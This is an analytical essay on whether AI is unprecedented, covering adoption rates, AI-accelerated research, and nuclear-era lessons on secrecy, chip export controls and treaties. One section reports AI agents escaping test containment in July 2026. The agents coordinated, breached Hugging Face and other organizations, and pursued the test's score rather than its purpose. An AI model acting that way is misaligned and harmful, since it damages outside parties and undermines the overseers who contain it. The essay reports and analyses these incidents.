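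The opposing camp makes a similar argument. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that if AI advances as much as he expects, it can't be treated as a normal technology. A 2026 rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the view that AI is normal is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Clark's company benefits if people believe its product is extraordinary, and people who dislike disruption are comforted by believing it is not, so motives are weak evidence for either view. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) makes a better criticism of the novelty camp, objecting that many writers on AGI treat it less as a technology than as a philosopher's stone that would simply dissolve the institutions around it. Anyone who expects institutions to stop mattering should explain how that would happen.

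### How fast has AI spread?

If AI is new in degree, it should spread faster than earlier technologies did. The most cited comparison is by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, reported in the Harvard Gazette (2024). The starting dates below are the usual ones for this comparison.

| Technology | Starting date | Age when surveyed | Share using it | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
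| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Just under 2 years | Nearly 40% | Online panel, ages 18–64 |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 2 years | 20% | Government household survey |
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 3 years | 20% | Government household survey |

The AI survey copied much of its structure from the government's Current Population Survey, which supplied the older figures, so the comparison is better than most. But the AI survey used an online panel, which probably raises the AI figure even after weighting, because everyone in the panel already uses the internet. In the government survey, one person often answers for the whole household and may not know what everyone else uses. The comparison also depends on the starting dates. Counted from the release of the Apple II in 1977, the personal computer took seven years to reach 20%.

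The definition of use matters even more. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that 10% of the US population used ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its release. That is a quarter of the 40% figure at nearly the same age, though the 10% counts only ChatGPT and is a share of the whole population. Epoch AI also warns that older statistics often count households while the new ones count individuals. Still, the weekly share reached 30% about six months later, which is very fast.

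Surveys from 2025 gave similar figures for regular AI use but differed more on occasional use. In May, NORC (2025), a research organization at the University of Chicago, found that 26% of American adults used AI at least weekly for personal activities (14% daily and 12% weekly) and 49% used it at all. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* cites a YouGov survey from the same year in which 28% used AI tools at least weekly and 56% used them at all.

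Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment isn't diffusion. A company can now offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it or change how they work. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took a year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried one on a given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but the share asking it for help with diagnosis had risen only from 11% to 12% in a year.

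One of these examples also counts against them. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Adoption had seemed slow because people were still learning, but part of the reason was a menu they didn't bother to open, and one product release removed that barrier. Some barriers to diffusion can probably be removed this quickly, while others, like the layout of an old factory, take longer. We can't tell the two kinds apart in advance from adoption statistics.

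Firms are adopting AI more slowly than individuals. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. It used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services, which gave much lower figures. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that, with the question unchanged, the share saying yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If adoption kept rising at that rate, half of US firms would be using AI in a little over four and a half years. It could happen sooner, since adoption usually speeds up in its early stages. But the survey counts a firm that used AI once in the period the same as one that has reorganized around it. Workers may be ahead of their employers, since 28% of employed adults in the 2024 survey already used generative AI at work.

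These figures support the view that AI is new in degree for individuals, who took it up about twice as fast as the internet on the best available comparison. This is partly because they could use earlier technologies to reach it. People needed a new and expensive machine to try the internet in 1997, but most could try ChatGPT on a phone they already owned. For firms, the evidence so far fits the older pattern of gradual change fairly well.

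### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The best evidence that AI is new in kind would be a feedback loop inside the labs, with AI helping to build better AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That is a remarkable change in six months, if the measure is sound. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and humans still supervise the work that Claude leads.

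If Claude finished its 26% share of the work instantly and everyone else took as long as before, research would go only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. At a 90% share, it would go ten times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because this calculation leaves out AI's help with the work that people lead and the extra projects that agents can run in parallel. It could also be smaller if a shortage of chips delays experiments, regardless of who designs them.

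OpenAI's account of its own research is similar. Discussing it on his weblog (2026), the programmer Simon Willison notes that coding agents took off inside the company in 2026. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it has built an automated research "intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. In *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), Help Net Security reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

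Independent tests of complete research projects have been less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers written for a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay on the same question, whose subtitle describes it as early evidence from two case studies. Two projects are a small sample, and the results go out of date quickly because each new model may do better.

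Ramez Naam, a novelist and technology forecaster, asked in September 2026 whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* he estimates that it would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger. A simplified loop shows what this means. Suppose that an improvement of 1 unit in AI leads, through better research, to a further improvement of r units, which leads to another of r², and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

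1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

A loop that has to become 5 to 10 times stronger to reach r = 1 now has an r of 0.1 to 0.2. AI's contribution would then add 11% to 25% in total to the original improvement before fading out. At r = 1 or above, improvement would continue without any further push from outside.

Naam's estimate depends on current data, and r could change. If people are the bottleneck, r could rise quickly once AI takes over the last tasks they do, but if chips are, it could stay low whatever AI learns to do. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same.

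The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the other direction. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 13, 2026), he says that earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, and that he now expects it by 2030. He thinks AI that matches the best human researchers at AI research is at most a couple of years off. Part of his evidence is an assessment that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published that month after spending three months inside Anthropic. Outside evaluators with that kind of access are a better source than a company's rating of itself.

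In a follow-up eleven days later, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel answered a reader who used AI at work every day and saw no sign of this. Patel agreed that models such as GPT-6 can't automate white-collar work, and said he had long argued that their weak ability to learn on the job holds them back. Patel and Narayanan therefore agree more than their headlines suggest about what AI does in an ordinary office in 2026. They disagree about whether AI research is different enough from ordinary office work for AI to advance much faster there. Earlier technologies can't settle that question, because none did research.

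### Agents that reached real systems

The events of July 2026 are the clearest evidence so far that AI can act in ways its developers didn't authorize. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

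Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, names the Hugging Face incident as one of two triggers for September's wave of public concern about AI safety, and says that such waves have come at least once a year since 2023. Sinha thinks both the fear of rogue minds and the hype about AI rest on broken metaphors. That is a fair warning about vocabulary, but the incident can be described without the word "rogue". The systems being tested crossed the test's boundary and affected a company that had not agreed to take part.

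Earlier software has also spread further than its author intended. The 1988 worm copied itself onto thousands of computers, but it followed fixed instructions, whereas the agents of 2026 divided up work and adapted to what they found. Biologists have long planned for organisms that escape from a laboratory, but a bacterium doesn't look for a way out. Dangerous experiments still need containment, but containment designed for things that can't plan may be too weak for agents that can.

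The incident is limited evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The agents' developers had given them a hacking task, and METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. Pursuing the score instead of the test's purpose resembles the mismatch that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but it doesn't show a long-term goal. People also found the breach, stopped it and investigated it, which is how engineers have learned from past accidents.

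Narayanan and Kapoor said in the guide that controlling AI without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. Two leading developers then failed to keep their systems inside their own tests. Better configuration might have prevented both failures, so control may still be possible with ordinary methods, but it looks harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested. The failures don't affect their economic argument, and they note that one can accept their view of the economy and reject their view of safety.

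### Old features in a new combination

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) describes AI as a continuation of earlier technological revolutions and a possible break with them. AI resembles nuclear technology in its risks, because harm could be global and irreversible. It resembles the Industrial Revolution in its economic effects, and as a product it continues fifty years of computing. The lessons from these comparisons can conflict. Nuclear history suggests restricting access to a dangerous technology, while the history of computing suggests that wide access produces most of the benefits.

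A new combination of features is a weak reason to reject precedents unless the features change one another's effects. Suppose we describe technologies by six yes-or-no features, which allow 64 combinations. Even if 24 past technologies each had a different combination, 40 combinations would have no precedent, so a new technology would often have one of them.

Concealment and rapid product change both have precedents, but in AI they could occur together and weaken the remedy that worked for tobacco. Tobacco companies concealed what they knew for decades, but cigarettes changed little in that time, so a study begun in the 1950s was still useful to a court in the 1990s. An AI company could have the same reasons to conceal a hazard while replacing its product several times a year. By the time outsiders had good evidence about one model, it might no longer be in use, and the evidence might not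 apply to its replacement.

Researchers can study such interactions by putting two precedents into one model. Stafford and colleagues (2022), whose work Hatz reviews, combined the security fears of a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of a patent race. In their model, spending on safety can increase total risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner, and closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Neither precedent contains this result on its own. Its value as a hypothesis depends on whether AI companies really respond to safety in that way, which researchers can investigate.

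### Every technology was once unprecedented

A common reply to claims that AI is unprecedented is that people said the same about earlier inventions. An article on the site of the technology publisher O'Reilly compares the belief that AI is unprecedented to a bad map, and argues that this belief has shaped investment and government policy and could be wrong. Mint's *Why fears over an AI apocalypse could do India good* recalls critics who complained that the telegraph delivered news too fast for the truth, and the Luddites, who saw machines threaten their work.

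The reply is right that novelty alone doesn't make earlier lessons useless, just as falling outside the convex hull of past cases doesn't. But it doesn't show that AI's new features are harmless, or that past fears were mistaken. Mint adds that machines did destroy the Luddites' livelihoods and that not every worker shared in the later gains. A record of survival also can't rule out a rare disaster. Suppose that 24 earlier technologies alarmed people and none caused a global catastrophe. If each had carried a 12% chance of one, there would still have been about a 5% chance of getting through all 24 safely. The record is also biased, because if any of them had ended civilization, nobody would be left to record it.

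The atomic bomb is the most useful example, because it was unprecedented and we know which older lessons survived it. In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that armed forces had existed to win wars and would now have to exist mainly to prevent them. Once both sides could destroy each other's cities, much of what generals had learned about winning by destroying more than the enemy was no longer a safe guide. The bomb had changed a condition those lessons depended on, but it had not changed how knowledge spreads between rival states. The American monopoly lasted only about as long as Bush and Conant had warned it would.

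## Which lessons about mechanisms still hold for AI?

People who draw on history for AI often hope that some older lessons will still hold even if others don't, as happened with the atomic bomb. On their view, no past technology has to resemble AI as a whole, because a single past process, such as the way secrets leak, may also operate in AI. This standard is much easier to meet, but it still requires a way to tell whether the process does operate in AI, which philosophers of science have found harder than it sounds.

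### What a cause needs around it

In the 1980s and 1990s, the World Bank financed a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. It fed children, provided health care and taught pregnant women how to nourish their families. Malnutrition fell, and the Bank's evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this project and other nutrition programs. The Bank then financed a similar project in Bangladesh. After six years, malnutrition was as common in areas with the project as in areas without it, although caregivers in the project areas knew more about looking after children.

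In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, Cartwright (2012) blames the planners of a nutrition program in Bangladesh for assuming that what had worked in one place would work in the next. A policy rarely works without its *support factors*, the other things it needs to have an effect. The program taught mothers about nutrition, but this changed little because, according to the World Bank's evaluators, men in rural Bangladesh usually did the shopping and mothers-in-law often controlled the food.

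For each person or place u, Cartwright writes the relationship like this:

Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)·X(u) + W(u)

In the equation Y = a + bX + W, Y is the outcome, X is the policy, a is a baseline and W is everything else that adds to the outcome. The term b stands for all the support factors together, meaning the conditions that determine how much effect the policy has, so it changes from place to place. A good experiment measures the average of b, which people tend to treat as a fixed number. As an invented example, suppose that teaching a mother about nutrition lowers her child's risk of malnutrition by 20 percentage points if she controls the food and has no effect otherwise. If 80% of mothers control the food in one region and 10% in another, the same lessons lower the average risk by 16 points in the first and 2 in the second.

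Cartwright distinguishes the claim "it works somewhere" from "it will work for us". Santiago Levy, who designed Mexico's program of payments to mothers who take their children to clinics, says that many countries now want such a program even though it will obviously fail there, in some cases because they don't have the clinics.

### The extrapolator's circle

The natural remedy is to check whether AI has the same mechanism and support factors, but a complete check would make the historical case unnecessary. Suppose we know from history that X changes Z, and that Z then changes Y. If we confirmed both steps in AI, we would already know that X causes Y there. Philosophers call this problem the *extrapolator's circle*. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) explains that a past case is useful only if partial knowledge of the new setting is enough to apply it.

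*Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal experiments, divides the problem of applying animal results to humans into two tasks. Researchers have to justify applying a result despite relevant differences between humans and the animal. They also have to judge whether the animal is a suitable model when they know little about how the process works in humans.

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel proposes *comparative process tracing* to judge whether a mechanism found in one case also holds in another. A researcher works out the whole mechanism in the case that is easier to study, then compares it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. Comparing one late stage can be enough if every route from cause to effect passes through it, because any earlier difference that matters will show up there.

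Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a mold poison that causes liver cancer much more readily in some species than in others because their bodies process it differently. People exposed to it had high rates of liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Toxicologists compared the stages where species were known to differ and found that humans process the poison more like rats, which are vulnerable, than like mice, which are resistant. This let them draw a conclusion without tracing every step in humans.

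Khosrowi thinks this works for some questions and not others. In *attributive* extrapolation, the cause and the suspected effect have both occurred in the target, and researchers want to know whether one produced the other. The aflatoxin question was attributive. In *predictive* extrapolation, neither has occurred yet, so there are no data about the late stage to compare. Khosrowi suggests that economists, who prefer statistics, consider qualitative evidence too.

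We can check some historical lessons against evidence from AI, but not others. AI companies already keep secrets and governments already restrict chip exports, so we can observe some of the effects. Nobody has yet proposed anything like the Baruch Plan to a rival in AI.

### Secrets leak and leads shrink

British scientists concluded in the summer of 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, and Soviet intelligence had a summary of their report by September. American chemists isolated plutonium early in 1941, and Soviet scientists learned in March 1943 that reactors could make it for a bomb. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) infers that a group with security as strict as wartime Los Alamos would still lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. He concludes that AI companies can't leave safety research until just before they build very powerful systems,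 because rivals would be too close behind to allow time for it.

Some of the leaks didn't involve spies. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, an account of the project that left out the most sensitive details. The first edition included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which fission products choke the chain reaction, but officials deleted it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

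But the United States lost its lead in weapons much more slowly than its ideas spread. Ord gives the dates when five countries first had each technology, and the table shows these as years behind the United States.

| | First US success | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 4 | 7 | 15 | 19 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1 | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1 | 9 | 26 | 12 |

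The Soviet fusion test of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and a true fusion bomb followed in 1955, so the Soviet lag behind the United States could also be counted as three years. Britain bought its missiles from the United States.

Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. On that estimate, the first Soviet bomb would otherwise have come five or six years after the American one instead of four, so the spies shortened the American lead by a fifth to a third. Britain had scientists inside Los Alamos, and its first bomb still came seven years after the American one. The scientific work accounted for only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost, and most of the rest went into enormous plants that any rival would also have to build.

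Two lessons here have different support factors. The first is that ideas leak if somebody wants them and is paying attention. Germany and Japan seem to have achieved little by spying, and Soviet scientists overlooked for three years a published American paper on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. The second is that a lead shrinks only if the rival can also act on the ideas.

The support factors for leaks are present in AI. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers for the benefit of China. The following month Anthropic said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models to train their own. Anthropic favors tighter controls on China, so its account isn't neutral.

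Rivals have also caught up quickly without any proven theft. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, its first "thinking" model, and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model with comparable scores on many tests. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek published a plausible method of its own, and o1's release had already shown that such a model was possible. Ord counts the feasibility of the atomic bomb among the Manhattan Project's most important secrets, because governments that knew the bomb could be built also knew that a huge investment would pay off. An AI company reveals the same kind of information whenever it releases a product.

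In November 2025 MIRI, which drafted the treaty to halt the most advanced AI development, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That is within Ord's range, but it measures how well models perform, not how fast ideas spread. It also doesn't show that leaks are responsible, because AI companies, like the liver cancer patients, have been exposed to several possible causes at once. Researchers publish papers, employees change jobs, and people reach the same idea independently. The cause matters for policy because better security would lengthen the lead only if theft is shortening it.

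The bomb and AI are best compared at the stage where a rival turns ideas into a working system. The bomb required uranium and plutonium plants, while AI requires computing power, which China has in substantial though restricted amounts. MIRI expects that if the United States and China both stopped, the next country would need a couple of years to reach the frontier. That country's researchers can read the same papers as China's, so they must lack something else, such as chips, money or experienced staff.

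The lesson that ideas leak holds for AI, and the AI companies' own experience is now better evidence for it than the Manhattan Project. AI companies haven't tried security as strict as that at Los Alamos, where spies still got through, so the nuclear case remains useful for judging it. The lesson that a leader's advantage shrinks holds for rivals with enough chips, but should not be applied to everyone else.

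### From uranium to chips

If a technology needs a scarce input, whoever controls the input can control who gets the technology. By the end of World War II, the United States and Britain held about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. According to Ord, this caused the Soviet Union real difficulty, and the uranium it seized in Germany brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year. Control of the ore delayed the Soviet bomb but didn't prevent it.

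Governments later focused on controlling enriched uranium and plutonium. Carl Robichaud, who makes grants for work on nuclear risk, writes in Asterisk that they tightened these controls after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The main exporters listed the equipment that required IAEA inspections and set common guidelines for sales. The CIA had predicted that ten more countries might develop nuclear weapons, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did.

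Like Rosenthal and Stern, Robichaud thinks controls on nuclear materials worked alongside alliances and sanctions. He puts most weight on the decisions of governments, most of which weighed the pros and cons and chose not to build a bomb, and on a growing belief that nuclear weapons are illegitimate. About two dozen countries have some ability to build a bomb but haven't built one, so a shortage of material can't be the reason. The nuclear record is good evidence that the controls make a bomb slower and more expensive to build, but it doesn't show how well they would work alone against a government determined to have one.

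AI chips share some of the features that made control of nuclear materials possible:

| | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | Few | Few |
| Ease of detection | Radioactive | Not radioactive, though large data centers use a lot of electricity |
| Amount needed | Fixed by physics | Falls as methods improve |
| Needed again for each copy | Yes | Not to copy a trained model, only to run it |
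| Useful life | Many centuries | A few years |

The difference in the last row is an advantage for chip controls. A country can keep plutonium indefinitely once it has made it, but a country that buys chips must keep buying new ones to stay competitive.

Baker (2023), as described in Hatz's review, argues that verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than the verification nuclear inspectors have already handled, if inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips that would build on today's export controls and support an international AI agency. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn disagree in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), stressing that people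 can copy a model, whereas nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials, and that chips may not remain a constraint.

The two mechanisms are most likely to differ at the stage in the table's third row, and MIRI's draft treaty shows why this matters. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (the individual calculations a chip performs) and require approval for runs above 10²². It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at half speed in practice, 16 of them would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks and 10²⁴ in about four years. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore easily evade the approval rule but not the ban.

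That calculation assumes that a given number of operations always produces the same capability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Training DeepSeek's R1 took around 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed limit. At that rate, the requirement would halve twice in about 16 months, and developers could then match R1 without exceeding the limit. MIRI recognizes the problem, so its draft would also restrict research into better algorithms. The NPT has never had to restrict physics research, because no discovery would let anyone make a bomb from a gram of plutonium.

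Export controls provide more direct evidence. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip that complied with the rules, but the United States banned that too a year later. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The controls have evidently made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies but have not kept them far from the frontier.

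Nuclear suppliers also wanted to keep their controls, but the United States, the main supplier of AI chips, has been less consistent. The National Institute for Public Policy recounts that in 2025 the US Commerce Department rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule two days before it was to take effect. The rule would have limited chip exports to most of the world, and the department argued that it would have held back American innovation. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip more powerful than the H800, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

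Input control therefore holds for AI in a weaker form. It can slow a rival and limit how many large systems the rival trains and runs. The evidence gives little reason to expect that it can keep a determined country from gaining a given capability for decades, which is what many people hope to copy from nuclear history.

### Bargains that fix one side's lead

The last mechanism concerns offers made by the side that is ahead. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded from the Baruch Plan that a rival will refuse a deal that locks in the leader's advantage.

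The NPT complicates this lesson because it is an unequal bargain. It forbids nuclear weapons to all but five states, which may keep theirs indefinitely in exchange for a promise to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline. According to Robichaud, 191 states have signed it. So most states will sometimes accept a treaty that locks in another country's lead.

The five governments that refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty were different because they wanted a bomb and managed to build one. France and China stayed out until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Robichaud quotes Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate who answered Baruch, as writing 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the American offer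 to disarm eventually a "pinky promise".

Many of the states that accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty got something in return. The United States and the Soviet Union protected their allies, and members could get help with civilian nuclear power. Many of these states also saw little use for nuclear weapons. The lesson should therefore be that a state will refuse a bargain that locks in a rival's lead if it can catch up on its own, fears what the rival would do with the lead, and gets too little in exchange.

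China meets the first condition, as the short lag between Chinese and American models shows. There is also good evidence for the second, since both governments treat AI as a contest for military and economic power. NIPP describes the United States as publicly committed to winning a race. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, responded with a plan for global AI governance and a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, in which China would have the founder's role that the United States had at the start of the nuclear age. Neither government has offered an arrangement that it would accept if the positions were reversed.

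A small episode that summer tested the third condition. Washington again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip well below its best, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. The *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's remarks had offended them, but resentment at the terms was probably only part of the reason. Officials also said they were worried about hidden access to the chips, and they wanted customers for China's own chipmakers. Still, the country that was behind turned down a useful chip when the leader presented the sale as a way to stay ahead.

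The United States and China have had more success with commitments that bind both equally. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two countries' September 2026 agreement to hold regular talks on AI also leaves neither side ahead. Both agreements are weak evidence that equal terms help, because neither government gave up anything it wanted. An equal limit that required both to give up a lot would be a stronger test.

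Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would accept the same ceiling on training and jointly lead the body that enforces it. MIRI admits that this would give up the American lead, which makes Washington more likely than Beijing to refuse, much as it was reluctant to give up its nuclear monopoly in 1946. Belfield's proposals include an AI partnership of the United States and its allies, which China has good reason to see as an attempt to lock in their lead.

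Countries further behind in AI are in the position of the NPT's non-nuclear members. In a talk on the draft *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a co-author cites the NPT as a useful precedent. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would limit the spread of advanced AI while sharing its benefits and setting norms for its use. But most countries lost little by giving up the bomb, and giving up advanced AI could deprive them of a large part of their future economic growth, so they would need much more in return than the help with civilian reactors that the NPT offers.

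The lesson holds between the United States and China as a warning about which offers will fail. Nobody has made such an offer on AI, so this is a prediction based on statements and smaller dealings. The lesson gives much less guidance about countries that couldn't catch up alone, which are most of the countries a treaty would have to include.

### When mechanisms push in opposite directions

A mechanism can work as it did before and still not produce the same result, because another mechanism offsets it. In Khosrowi's example, extra tutoring helps students in one school but lowers scores in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs it. Knowing that tutoring helps students review their lessons isn't enough to predict its effect in the second school.

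Chip controls face this problem more than the other two. They deny a rival computing power, but they also give it a reason to use chips more efficiently and to build its own. Suppose that controls leave a country with a quarter of the chips it would have had, and that its engineers respond by halving the computing power each model needs. The country then has half the effective computing power it would have had. If the engineers publish their methods, as DeepSeek did, competitors can adopt them, and the country is back to a quarter in relative terms. A domestic chip industry would offset the controls for longer. A uranium embargo could not have prompted similar gains in efficiency, because physicists could not have kept halving the material a bomb needs every eight months.

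Faster research by the leading company can offset the leaking of its secrets. If AI doubles the pace of its research, a six-month lead would contain a year's progress at the old rate. Its ideas could leak as fast as ever while its advantage in capability grew. This doesn't undermine the lesson that ideas leak, but it is a reason to doubt that a short lag will always mean a small lead.

Shared fear might offset a rival's objection to unequal terms, since a serious accident could make both governments want an agreement more than they want to be ahead. But the nuclear case gives little reason to expect this, because the Baruch Plan failed even after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities.

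### Abstract enough to fit anything

Rol and Cartwright (2012), in *Warranting the use of causal claims*, point out that researchers often describe a cause too concretely for the claim to apply elsewhere. "Recruiting communist students at Cambridge reveals atomic secrets" is true but useless for AI. Researchers can fix this by describing the cause more abstractly, as in "rivals recruit insiders who sympathize with them". But "information spreads" is too abstract, because it covers every technology in history and no longer predicts anything in particular.

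One check is to ask what would count against a lesson. Ord's version of the secrecy lesson passes, because it would be wrong if a leading AI company kept a key idea from well-resourced rivals for five years. "Secrets always get out eventually" fails, because its defender can always say the secret will get out later. The lesson about chips passes if it specifies a level of capability and a date. "Controlling the hardware gives governments leverage" is nearly always true, and an official can't learn from it how much leverage governments have, or over what.

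The objection is most serious for the lesson about bargains, because people can call a deal unfair after someone has rejected it. Researchers have to judge the terms without knowing the answer. The Baruch Plan and the NPT were both unequal on paper, yet most of the world signed the NPT. To predict how China would answer an American offer on AI, researchers could start by scoring past offers this way, including those that never became treaties.
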